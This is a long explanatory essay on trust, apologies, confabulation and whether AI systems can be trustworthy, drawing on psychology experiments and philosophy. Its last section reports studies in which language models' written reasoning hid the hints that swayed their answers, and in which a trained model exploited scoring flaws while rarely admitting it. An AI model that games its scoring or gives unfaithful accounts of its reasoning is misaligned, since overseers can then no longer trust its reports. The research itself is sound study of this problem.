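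Before the first two rounds, half of the participants received false messages from the other player saying that he would return $12. Before the third round, some participants in each half received a promise that he would always return $9, some received an apology, some received both, and some received neither.

Among people who hadn't received the false messages, the promise raised the share who passed their money in round 3 by 58 percentage points. The apology raised it by only 6 points, which could easily be chance. By round 6, the promise made a difference of only 7 points, because people who had heard nothing from the partner had by then seen him return $9 three times, which did nearly as much to restore their trust as the promise had done immediately.

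The same promise was less effective after deception, raising passing in round 3 by only about 7 percentage points among participants who had received the false messages. When the partner sent no promise or apology, participants he had lied to were still 36 percentage points less likely to pass their money in round 6 than those he had exploited without lying. Without a later message, those he had lied to also rated his trustworthiness lower at the end of the game, at an average of 2.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.5 among those he had not lied to.

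Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers". That claim goes further than their evidence, since participants saw only five honest rounds and the long-term gap of 37 points was projected from a statistical model. A safer conclusion is that five honest rounds weren't enough to restore trust between strangers. Trust between old friends might recover faster because they know more about each other, or more slowly because they feel the betrayal more.

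We also learn little about explanations from how poorly the apology worked. The partner wrote that he had "really screwed up" and was very sorry for trying to take so much, but he didn't say why he had done it or mention his lies. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that an apology might have worked better if it had included an explanation or an offer to make up for the loss.

They also point out that the accountant in the study by Kim and colleagues promised that it wouldn't happen again, which may partly explain why her apology worked. Tomlinson (2012), in *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust*, also used the Trust Game to separate the effects of apologies and promises, and found that the effect of an apology depended on whether a promise came with it.

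### Forgiving and trusting again

Apologies look more effective in research on forgiveness. *Revisiting the Power of Apology* (2025), a meta-analysis of 87 journal articles, found that apologies promote forgiveness and reduce aggression and the desire for revenge. The size of the effect varied with the kind of relationship and the circumstances of the offence. *Examining the dynamic impact of emotional apologies on forgiveness* (Russell, Hepper and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 22 studies on how apologies that express emotion affect forgiveness.

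But forgiving someone doesn't commit you to relying on them again. You might forgive your brother for gambling away a loan and still refuse to lend him anything else. An apology can help you stop resenting what he did without giving you any reason to expect him to behave differently. This may be partly why an apology did so little in the Trust Game, where participants had to decide whether to risk more money.

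Research on couples is closer to the situations in which most people need to rebuild trust. In *How Can I Trust You Again?*, people whose romantic partners had betrayed them rated their trust in the partner before the betrayal, just after they discovered it, and at the time of the survey. On average, they had regained about one point on the trust scale since the discovery. Recovery correlated at 0.55 with the partner's remorse and acceptance of responsibility, and at 0.44 with the partner's openness and honesty. It also correlated with explanation, though less strongly than with remorse.

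The correlations don't show that openness restored anyone's trust. People who had come to trust their partner again may have remembered him as more open than he was, and a partner who wanted to save the relationship may have done many other helpful things at the same time. Openness was also strongly correlated (0.81) with letting the betrayed person monitor the partner, so some of these people may have relied more on what they could see on his phone than on what he told them.

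### Well-meant lies and empty reasons

*Prosocial Lies* (2015), a series of experiments by Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer, suggests that lies do not always harm trust. The experiments examined lies that benefit the person who hears them. Participants passed more money in the Trust Game to people who had told such lies than to people who had been honest at someone else's expense. Good intentions mattered far more to participants than honesty did.

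The liars didn't gain every kind of trust. In another game Levine and Schweitzer devised, participants could either rely on what someone told them or check it, and there the same lies made people less trusting. This seems sensible, because a friend who praises your terrible speech to cheer you up before a party shows you that she is kind, but also that you should ask somebody else before you give the speech again. The devoted brother who hides a frightening diagnosis from his sister likewise gives her evidence that he cares about her and that she should check what he tells her.

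Even a reason that explains nothing can sometimes persuade people to agree to a request. In a 1978 study by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, an experimenter asked 120 people at a library photocopier for permission to go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the experimenter claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using a photocopier.

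The small-request groups had only about fifteen people each, so the jump from 60% to 93% is a difference of five people. When the request was large, agreement was 24% with or without the empty reason, but rose to 42% when the person asking said they were in a rush. People seem to have paid attention to the reason once agreeing would inconvenience them.

The study measured compliance rather than trust. A man who lets a stranger use the copier before him may believe her, or he may just think that arguing would take longer than letting her make five copies. He isn't entrusting her with anything he cares about, and if she turned out to have no copies to make, he would feel more puzzled than betrayed.

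### Trust that is raised and trust that is well placed

Most of these experiments can show whether a reply raised trust, but not whether the person giving it deserved more trust. The accountant in the video was an actress reading a script. In the first study, her denial of fraud would have raised the students' trust just as much if she had been a real candidate who was guilty, because they had no way to tell the difference.

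The repeated game gives a better idea of when trust was well placed, because the partner's moves were fixed in advance. After breaking a promise and returning nothing in round 1, he wrote to half of the participants, "I'll really return $12 this time." They were 35 percentage points more likely to pass their money in round 2 than participants who received no message, but he again kept everything he was passed. From round 3 onwards, he returned $9 to anyone who passed him $6. Participants who held back because of his earlier lies had good reason to be suspicious, but they gave up $3 a round.

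A better test would let real people explain themselves in their own words, some of them truthfully, and then give them a chance to cheat. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues did something similar when they checked whether players who helped without looking at the cost gave back more money. A study of explanations could likewise check whether people who told the truth about their reasons were trusted more, and whether they honored that trust.

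## Can people explain their own reasons accurately?

People can tell the truth about their reasons only if they know what those reasons were. Suppose the merchant tells the woman who has moved to his town that he is honest on principle, and believes it. But he has never had a safe chance to make a lot of money by cheating, and he would take one if he did. He is mistaken about himself, not lying to her. Philosophers and psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a sincere but false account of one's own reasons.

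If people often confabulate, accurate explanations may not help to keep trust. Friends and colleagues explain themselves to one another all the time, and many trust each other for decades. Perhaps most of their explanations are wrong, so accuracy can't be what keeps their trust. Or perhaps accuracy does matter, and ordinary people are less trustworthy than they seem, because they keep giving assurances about themselves without knowing whether they are true.

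### Hidden self-love

Kant argued in the *Groundwork* that nobody can be completely certain that anyone has ever acted purely from duty. People may make a great sacrifice, examine themselves as strictly as they can, and find no motive except duty strong enough to have moved them. Even then, he thought, they can't safely rule out that "some covert impulse of self-love" was the real cause. He thought that we like to credit ourselves with nobler motives than we have.

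Kant doubted that people can be certain their motives are pure, but a customer doesn't need certainty or purity. She can accept a little self-love in the merchant as long as it doesn't affect his prices. Kant also expected people to err in their own favour, so his doubt applies less to a merchant who admits that he is honest because it is good for business. But psychologists have since found that people misjudge their reasons even when the mistake doesn't flatter them.

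### Stockings and a job applicant

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no.

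People also reported influences that seem to have had no effect. Ninety students watched a short documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise didn't lower the film's average ratings, but 55% of the students who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Unless it raised other students' ratings by about as much, many of that 55% must have been wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer questions about their own reasons by working out what would plausibly have influenced them. A man asked why he enjoyed a party may say he liked the people there. They suspect he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. On this view he may well be right, but an outsider could have made the same guess.

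Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a hiring decision, which people often have to explain. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. They read different versions, because the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants judged the applicant in four respects and said how each detail had affected their judgements. Other people, who hadn't read the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgements.

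The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match at all.

| Judgement of the applicant | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The participants correctly reported what influenced their judgements of intelligence, probably because it is well known that good credentials suggest intelligence. Their reports about the other three judgements were nearly useless, and closely resembled the guesses of people who had never seen the file.

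These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each detail, so a single unusual detail could change it a great deal. Other psychologists later reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that the participants had some access to their own mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. They also accept that people are often right about their reasons. Admissions officers and car mechanics, for example, should be fairly accurate about how they reach their decisions, because they have learned clear rules and regularly find out whether they are following them.

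A person's reason also differs from whatever caused her to have it. Perhaps the right-hand pair seemed softest to a shopper because she looked at it last, and she chose it for its softness. If so, she named her motivating reason correctly, although it was false, as Othello's was. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related criticism, that sceptics about introspection have wrongly expected it to reveal the causes of a mental process, when its proper object is the process itself. But the shopper may instead have reached for the last pair out of habit and noticed its softness only when the interviewer asked, and the study doesn't show which of these happened.

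Even if the shopper was right about her reason, someone deciding whether to trust her may also need to know what caused her choice. A job candidate who hears that he seemed "a bit vague" would want to know if he seemed vague only because the interviewer disliked him. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which students watched a teacher with a European accent act either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the cold version found his accent and mannerisms irritating, while most who saw the warm version found them attractive. The students who disliked him insisted that his accent and mannerisms were the reason, when in fact disliking him had made them find these irritating.

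### Defending the wrong face

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect confabulation in individuals. They asked 120 participants to choose the more attractive face in each of fifteen pairs of photographs of women. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three occasions, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

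When Johansson and colleagues switched the face a participant had chosen for one they had rejected, participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13%. Including switches that people identified in an interview afterwards raised the total to no more than 26%. Most participants who missed a switch gave reasons for choosing the rejected face, and independent raters found these reasons as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices. Among participants who hadn't noticed any of the switches, 84% believed they would notice one if it happened.

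Some of the reasons must have been confabulations, because they mentioned features of the wrong face, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman praised her smile. The study shows that listeners can't take confidence and detail as signs that an explanation is true, but it doesn't show that people are usually wrong about choices they really made.

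Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented this "choice blindness" as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which people often cited but no longer followed up. Critics have since asked whether the participants were really blind to the switch. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, repeated the experiment on a computer, using colour photographs and no conjuring. Their 41 participants had five seconds to look at each picture before explaining why they had chosen it. The participants pointed out 56% of the switches at the time, and the total rose to 92% when they could look through all the pairs again later.

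Some of them may have worked out which pictures had changed only when they saw the pairs again. But 30 of the 41 mentioned the switches before the researchers revealed them, and participants' pupils widened more at switched pictures, even when they said nothing. Ten participants never objected at the time. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures anyway.

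Those eight people knew the picture wasn't the one they had chosen, so they weren't confabulating. They understood themselves better than the original experiment would suggest, but they were less truthful. Their explanations would have misled a listener who believed them, whether confabulated or not.

Grassi and colleagues can't show that the participants in 2005 also noticed the switches, because a skilful conjuring trick gives people less reason to be suspicious. *This is the person you selected* (2014) describes a field study in which pedestrians identified a person and the researchers then changed their selection. 68% didn't report the change at the time, and 40% were still unaware of it when questioned afterwards. So some, but not all, of the people who don't report a change have noticed it.

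We can't learn much from these experiments about decisions that people have thought hard about. Grassi and colleagues point out that most of them used choices with no consequences for the participants. In their own experiment, people were more likely to report a switch when they were more confident in their choice. A man who has spent three months deciding whether to move his mother into a care home would certainly notice if a friend congratulated him on the opposite decision. He could also list most of what he had considered, since even Nisbett and Wilson allow that people know what they were attending to and what they intended. But even after long deliberation, people may not know which reason was decisive. He might say he did it for her safety when his own exhaustion finally decided it.

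### The manager's letter

Carol runs a small museum and needs a deputy. She interviews Marek, rejects him, and writes to tell him that he doesn't have enough experience with budgets. She believes this, but she disliked his foreign accent from the first minute and thought of budgets only when she wrote the letter. She would have hired a local candidate with the same experience.

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that people don't normally find out what they think by looking inward. If a friend asks whether you believe it will rain, you consider the weather, not your own mind. Similarly, if she asks what you are going to do and why, you consider what there is reason to do. When you answer, you are partly making up your mind, not simply reporting something you have discovered about yourself.

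This would help Carol if she were still deciding. She could open Marek's file, consider what the job requires, and conclude that his lack of budget experience rules him out. If she rejected him for that reason, her explanation would be true. But she had already rejected him when she wrote the letter, and deciding then that budget experience mattered couldn't change why. Even if she had thought about budgets first, her dislike of his accent might have made a small gap in his experience look large. Moran recognises that people sometimes have to learn about their own attitudes from evidence, as they would learn about someone else's, and Carol is in that position.

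Victoria McGeer thinks a truster's hope can encourage people to live up to it, and that explanations work similarly. People who have given a reason tend to adjust their behaviour to fit it, partly because others will hold them to it. An explanation that was false when someone gave it can therefore become true of what they do later. If Carol's next candidate is a local man who has never managed a budget, she may remember her letter and turn him down as well. If Marek takes a course in budgeting and applies again, she will have to find a new objection or take him seriously.

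Later candidates may benefit from more consistent treatment as a result, but Carol's account of why she rejected Marek is still false. She may also be holding herself to a bad rule, since she never asked whether a deputy needs much experience with budgets. The rule also doesn't protect the next candidate with an accent if he has managed budgets for years and Carol decides that he lacks "presence". McGeer's reply works best when somebody can notice such problems.

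In *Stranger than Fiction* (2018), Lisa Bortolotti argues that confabulation has benefits as well as costs. People who confabulate usually lack the information to explain themselves accurately, so their alternative is often to give no explanation. Giving one helps them see themselves as competent and fairly coherent agents. Bortolotti also points out that they can be right about what they think or have chosen, though a badly founded explanation often leads them to more badly founded beliefs.

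Carol is right that she didn't want to hire Marek, and her letter gives her colleagues something to question. One might ask whether the last deputy had ever managed a budget. If she had written only that she didn't know why she had rejected him, they might have had less to discuss. But most of the benefit goes to Carol, while Marek may spend six months and several hundred pounds on a course that won't get him the job.

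### What we can reasonably ask

Carol's letter does part of what an explanation should do, because in it she commits herself to a reason and acknowledges that Marek was entitled to one. But it misleads him about her motive and what she will do next. She also wronged him by acting on that motive, whether or not she knew about it.

The objection is therefore partly right. People are less reliable about their own reasons than they sound, especially when explaining a first impression. But this weakness is limited to one subject, so Carol's colleagues can doubt her account of why she found a stranger unimpressive and still trust her to say what she believes and to look after the museum's money. Their trust would probably suffer more if she knew her accounts were false, or didn't care whether they were, than if she were sometimes mistaken about herself.

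We can at least ask Carol to take some care and to be sincere, unlike the eight participants who knowingly defended the wrong pictures. Before sending the letter, she could have asked herself whether she would have turned down a local candidate with the same record. Better still, she could have written down what the job required before she met anyone, which would have put her in a position more like the admissions officers'.

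When she can't be sure of her reasons, she should say so. "I think it was the budgets, but I disliked him early on" would be a more accurate account than the one she gave. She is unlikely to put that in a letter to Marek, and the museum's lawyer would strongly object if she did, but she could say it to a colleague and ask him to interview Marek again. She doesn't need to hedge about every reason, since she can be quite confident about some, such as having left the office at five to catch a train.

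Carol should also correct her account of her reasons if her conduct contradicts it. Suppose that over several years she has interviewed twenty people with little experience of budgets, ten with foreign accents and ten without. She hired one person with a foreign accent and six without. If the seven jobs had been assigned at random among these twenty people, the chance that at most one would go to someone with a foreign accent would be about 3%. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the figures don't prove that accents influenced her, but they are better evidence about her reasons than more introspection would be. Her mistake about Marek was honest until she saw the figures. If she reads them and keeps telling candidates that only budget experience matters, without looking any further, they will have good reason to stop believing her.

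## How far do these notions apply to machines?

Suppose the merchant's granddaughter now sells remedies on a website, where a computer program answers questions. A customer who can't tell two remedies apart asks which to buy, and the program recommends the cheaper one. She relies on it much as earlier customers relied on the merchant, but it is less clear that she can trust it.

The program is a language model, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that its developers trained on huge amounts of text to produce useful replies. Governments and companies often say they want such systems to be trustworthy. In 2019, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "Trustworthy AI". Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, called the underlying idea "conceptual nonsense" because he thinks only people can be trustworthy.

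### Competence

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) criticises the phrase "trustworthy AI" but accepts that machines can be competent. Ryan grants that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. He treats competence mostly as an engineering problem that may be solved in time. Chess programs, for example, were poor in the early 1990s and are now excellent.

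The competence of a particular system is harder to judge. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) cites a 2019 review which found that AI systems already matched doctors at some diagnostic tasks. The reviewers' search had returned 31,587 articles, but only 14 of these compared doctors and machines on the same cases.

A good average can also hide a serious weakness. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues point out in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (2023) that some programs for detecting skin cancer do well in tests but much worse on dark skin. Suppose a test uses 950 photographs of light skin and 50 of dark skin, and the program gets 96% of the first group right but only 60% of the second. Its overall score is (912 + 30) ÷ 1,000, or about 94%. A patient with dark skin who heard only that figure would have far too much confidence in the program.

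*Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) defines reliability as consistent competence, which covers what a system would do in relevant new situations as well as what it has done. The paper discusses a program that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. Some staff found that when they reran the program on the same case, the score seemed to change at random. Unlike the staff, the program also couldn't recognise "retaliation reports", in which parents fighting over custody keep accusing each other, and it tended to give a family a higher score as reports accumulated, even if they were of this kind.

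Dorsch and Deroy want systems to assess the quality of their own information and communicate how reliable they are. The babysitter Tom has a similar duty to know what he can't do and tell parents. They mention the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a program's alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases it finds). If P is precision and R is recall, F1 = 2PR/(P + R). A program that raises 100 alarms, 80 of them correct, when there are 160 cancers to find has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of about 0.62. This is more informative than "94% accurate", but it gives each kind of mistake a fixed weight. Most patients would care much more about the 80 cancers the program missed than about the 20 false alarms.

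Moral competence is more controversial. Dorsch and Deroy draw on the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who distinguishes following a rule from accepting a norm. Two dogs that meet on neutral ground follow an elaborate ritual because their emotions move them to, while people can also understand a norm *as* a norm. Dorsch and Deroy argue that the AI systems of 2024 could do neither. They think emotion requires, among other things, a body whose internal balance must be regulated, which these systems lack.

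Even if they are right, a machine might do much of what we want from a morally competent person. Tom didn't realise that Ella's parents would want to hear about her fall. A monitor that reported every fall would have told them without understanding why it mattered. But the monitor's designers had to foresee falls, and babysitting also calls for judgement about things nobody foresaw. A language model can at least respond to an unfamiliar situation, so people can test how sensible its responses are without first settling whether it understands.

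### Machines without motives

Ryan and Hatherley both conclude that we can rely on AI systems but can't trust them. Ryan considers three kinds of account of trust. AI systems can meet the conditions of what he calls rational accounts, which treat trust as a prediction, but he agrees with critics of these accounts that they describe only reliance. Affective accounts, such as Jones's (1996), require goodwill, and Ryan argues that nothing matters to a system that can't feel, even if its programmers make it imitate concern. On normative accounts, a trusted person must be answerable for letting the truster down, and Ryan thinks an AI system isn't a suitable target for blame.

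He applies the betrayal test to an example from Herman Tavani. Tavani imagines a car with a robot driver called Johnny. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, so he tells Johnny to go through a red light, but Johnny refuses and won't let him take over. Tavani feels let down but admits it would be unfair to say Johnny betrayed him, since its programming left it no other choice.

Hatherley similarly argues that trusting an AI system makes no more sense than trusting the sun to rise. He quotes Hardin, who wrote that he wouldn't trust "a fully programmed automaton" even if it were designed to discover and serve his interests. This fits Hardin's view of trustworthiness, because the automaton wouldn't be serving him in order to keep their relationship going. Hatherley adds that when a program's wrong diagnosis kills a patient, we look for someone to blame among its designers, the doctor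 and the hospital.

He worries about what this means for medicine. If a program becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors ought to defer to it. A patient who has trusted his doctor for fifteen years may then depend on something he can't trust. That would be a real loss, but probably a partial one, because the patient could still trust his doctor to notice when the program had overlooked something and to tell him honestly what the diagnosis meant.

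The argument that machines can't be trustworthy assumes that trustworthiness requires a certain kind of motive and that machines have no motives. Hawley would reject the first assumption, since she thinks people can be trustworthy whatever their motives. The permissible-motive condition, even on the no-wrong reading, can't show that a program without motives is trustworthy, because the condition makes sense only for something that acts on motives. If it were enough to have no motive that could wrong the truster, a sturdy ladder would be trustworthy too.

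The second premise is plausible for a program that sorts photographs of moles. It is less obvious for a program that is told to book a holiday and tries another airline when the first has no seats. Such a program has a goal in the sense that it works towards a result and changes its approach when something gets in the way. That doesn't mean it wants anyone to have a holiday or cares whether they enjoy it. For programs like this, the lack of goodwill is a stronger objection than the lack of anything like a motive.

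### Is reliability enough?

Dorsch and Deroy agree that AI systems can't be morally trustworthy, but argue that we don't need them to be. In their example, you ask your partner to cut your hair. Your partner has never cut anyone's hair, so you have no evidence that they are reliable. But you know they would be careful, because they care how you would feel about a careless cut. Moral trust helps here because it partly makes up for the missing track record. Dorsch and Deroy argue that a well-tested program already has a track record, so we don't need moral trust to make up for the lack of one.

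They then imagine replacing the child welfare program with a perfectly moral person. This would do little to help the staff judge when a score is likely to be right, because a good person can still be wrong about which children are in danger. It also wouldn't help much if the program could feel emotions and report that fear lay behind a high score, because the staff would still have to work out what the fear was about.

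Dorsch and Deroy propose that scientists and policymakers should call something "trustworthy" only if they mean more than "reliable". Otherwise, people may think a system deserves praise, blame or loyalty.

This is sound advice about the child welfare program, but Dorsch and Deroy limit their claim to systems whose answers can be compared with known facts. For example, a laboratory can usually determine whether a mole in a photograph is cancerous. People also ask language models how to word a letter to an estranged sister, or whether to leave a job. These questions may have no agreed right answer, and there may be no record of how well the model has answered others like them. People who ask them are more like the person with the untrained hairdresser, except that they can't rely on knowing that the model cares about them.

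### Obligations from functions

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think machines can be trustworthy in a fuller sense. On their account, trustworthy people must have a strong disposition to meet their obligations. They extend this account to machines by arguing that a machine's obligations come from its functions.

A machine gets one kind of function from its designers' intentions. It can get another kind, which Simion and Kelp call an etiological function, from its history. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors and explains why there are still hearts. A kitchen knife has both kinds of function, since its maker meant it to cut and people have kept making knives because they cut.

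The difference matters when the design is bad. Suppose a developer designs a cancer-detection program that can't recognise the simplest tumours. It works as its designer intended, but people keep making programs of this type because they find tumours, so it fails to do what its type is supposed to do. According to Simion and Kelp, the historical function takes priority, and the program is less trustworthy than one that recognises simple tumours. They think Hawley's account can't easily give this result. If a machine's only commitments are those in its design, the bad program keeps all of them. And if avoiding unfulfilled commitments is enough, a self-driving car that wouldn't take anybody anywhere would be perfectly trustworthy.

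Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, objects that some systems have functions their users wouldn't welcome. YouTube's recommendation system has the function of keeping people watching, which earns advertising revenue, and research suggests that this has led it to recommend conspiracy theories disproportionately. If all functions count towards trustworthiness, the system could be perfectly trustworthy. Simion and Kelp could instead count only the function of representing things accurately, which a cancer-detection program has. But then they couldn't call AlphaCode, which writes useful computer code, any more trustworthy than YouTube's system.

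Replying in *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) accept that all functions count. They say YouTube's system may be perfectly trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who promptly kills whoever his boss tells him to.

The reply is consistent, but it doesn't give viewers what they need. The gang boss counts on his man to kill people, whereas viewers count on YouTube to suggest something worth their time, not to keep them watching. Calling the system trustworthy because it keeps them watching is rather like calling the prudent merchant trustworthy because he can be counted on to make a profit. That may be true from the owner's point of view, but the customer wanted to know whether to believe what the merchant said about the remedies.

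Rune Nyrup has a similar worry. According to Kelp and Simion, he proposes that a system's obligations come from the norms that *should* govern the social practice it takes part in. A program that advises on remedies would then have to meet the standards we expect of human advisers. Kelp and Simion reply that many machines have taken over human roles, for instance in factories, and that moral norms don't plausibly apply to these machines. They prefer to say that moral norms govern how *we* use the machines. If so, the complaint about YouTube's system should go to the company that runs it.

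Kelp and Simion also answer Fei Song, who objects that their account implies that AI systems can betray us. They aren't sure this implication is mistaken. In Hawley's example, a colleague who brings too much lunch lets nobody down if she stops, because nobody was entitled to expect it of her. A machine's function determines what it ought to do, so perhaps we are entitled to expect the machine to do it, and can feel betrayed if it fails. But hearts have functions too, and someone recovering from a heart attack wouldn't normally think his heart had wronged him. It seems that something can fail to do what it ought to do, in the sense of working badly, without owing anybody anything.

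They also appeal to ordinary language, since people say that they trust their car and don't trust the neighbour's old one. Zanotti and colleagues argue that this doesn't settle much, because people use "trust" and "rely" more or less interchangeably in everyday speech, and a person can "trust" her bathroom scales.

### Trust in people and institutions

Ryan accepts that trust has a place when people use AI systems. Someone who buys a lamp on eBay can trust the company, or the people who work there, to deal with fraud. She merely relies on the software to show her related products and process her payment. If the software harms her, it is the people responsible who have let her down, for example by not testing it properly.

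The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that it would be unfair to blame a manufacturer for what a learning machine does, because nobody has enough control over it. Ryan replies that companies are responsible for the safety of everything else they sell. If carmakers could blame a crash on the car's own decisions, they would probably put self-driving cars on the road before the cars were safe. He fears that calling the cars trustworthy would make this excuse easier to use.

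In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Purves, Sturm and Madock propose a way to call a machine trustworthy without treating it as a person. They regard an AI system as part of the institution that uses it, and discuss only systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit or harm. They consider such a system trustworthy if it is competent, responds to the morally important facts about the decision, and publicly provides evidence of both.

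A housing official who detests an applicant may still approve her claim because the rules entitle her to it. A program that replaces him won't detest her, but it still has to respond to the facts that matter, such as that she left a box blank because she had just come out of hospital. Purves and colleagues would also want the office to show applicants that the program can do this. Their three conditions don't include motives, but the second partly serves the same purpose as a condition on motives, since a decision that responds to the right facts is less likely to depend on the wrong ones.

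Zanotti and colleagues defend the phrase "Trustworthy AI" in another way. They accept that AI systems don't have motives, goodwill or moral obligations, so trust in a machine can't be quite the same as trust in a person. But they think the two have a common core. Both require reliability and something more, and both help people cope with risk when they are vulnerable. With a person, the extra element might be a moral obligation, such as a colleague's obligation not to let go of your ladder on purpose. With a machine, it consists of values such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy, which its developers and users have built into how it works and how they use it.

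Zanotti and colleagues argue that the word "reliable" leaves out qualities such as fairness and transparency. A program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes could be accurate overall while its mistakes fell mainly on one group of people. Ryan could reply that we can ask for a fair and transparent program without calling it trustworthy. The two sides would probably make similar demands of a hospital that wanted to buy an AI program. They disagree more about the risks of the word "trustworthy". Ryan worries that it will mislead people about what machines are, while Zanotti and colleagues worry that without it people will settle for accuracy.

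### Must a trusted machine be explainable?

The inner workings of many AI systems are opaque, even to their developers. Von Eschenbach thinks that trust requires some insight into how and why someone acts, and concludes that we should concentrate on making the people and institutions around AI trustworthy, not just the machine.

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, accepts that some kinds of trust require explanations, but argues that the kinds appropriate for AI do not. The human case suggests why someone might think this. An accurate explanation of a person's reasons is valuable largely because it reveals their motives. If a program that examines photographs of moles has no motives to reveal, a patient may need only evidence that it is usually right.

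In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) describes Baron as holding that we can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if we have good inductive evidence from its past performance. Ning Fan objects that such systems cannot be objects of trust because they are opaque. Robertson defends Baron's case as stronger than Fan allows.

Baron seems to be right that people can reasonably depend on something they can't explain. Doctors have often prescribed effective drugs before anyone knew how they worked. But a past record is good evidence only about similar cases. If a program has correctly judged a thousand moles on light skin, that is little evidence that it will correctly judge a mole on dark skin. A doctor who knows which features of a photograph the program responds to may be able to warn a patient with dark skin that it could be unreliable for her. Otherwise, somebody has to test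 the program on people like her.

Ferrario and Loi's *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022) connects explanation with a form of trust that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes as believing in someone's trustworthiness and relying on them "without monitoring". A dermatologist who checks every verdict a program gives doesn't trust it in this sense. Explanations support her trust only if they give her good reason to believe the program is trustworthy, and so lead her to check it less.

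Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations do this for the program's immediate users, partly because reading an explanation of each verdict is itself a way of checking it. But they think explanations can support the public's trust in a doctor and a program working together. A patient may have more reason to accept their joint verdict if the doctor can spot the program's mistakes, though the patient must then trust the doctor not to rely on the program completely.

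How explainable a system needs to be may also depend on what it is for. Simion and Kelp suggest that a program that decides who gets a mortgage should be explainable, because applicants need to know how to improve their chances next time. But they think a program that diagnoses cancer can be trustworthy even if patients can't follow how it works, since a detailed explanation would give most of them little understanding.

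An explanation of a mortgage decision helps only if it is accurate. Developers sometimes explain an opaque system with a second, simpler program that approximates it. *Justifiability and AI* reports the criticism that such programs rationalise decisions after the fact. If the second program gives low income as the reason for a rejection that was really based on postcode, the applicant may spend a year working overtime and then be rejected again. The paper proposes that we also ask whether a system's decisions are justifiable, and bases this on the distinction between motivating and justifying reasons. A bank could show that an applicant's low income was a good reason to refuse him, but it would still have to find out whether the system refused him for that reason.

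### Is a language model's stated reasoning accurate?

Language models can produce explanations of their answers in ordinary sentences, and many write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The model generates this reasoning in the same way as the answer, so the reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using a method similar to the experiment with identical stockings. They showed models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always the first option, then asked a new question. The models became more likely to choose the first option, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern, and often gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

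In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested models designed to reason at length. They asked a model each multiple-choice question with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to a computer system. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint, and they adjusted the results for switches that could have happened by chance.

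On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and that of another model, DeepSeek R1, 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six artificial settings where it could score points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

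These rates apply to two models from early 2025 and to one kind of influence, hints. Using a hint requires no working out, so a model can easily do it without writing anything about it. But in a long calculation, a model may need to write down the steps to get the right answer, and the text is then more likely to include what influenced that answer.

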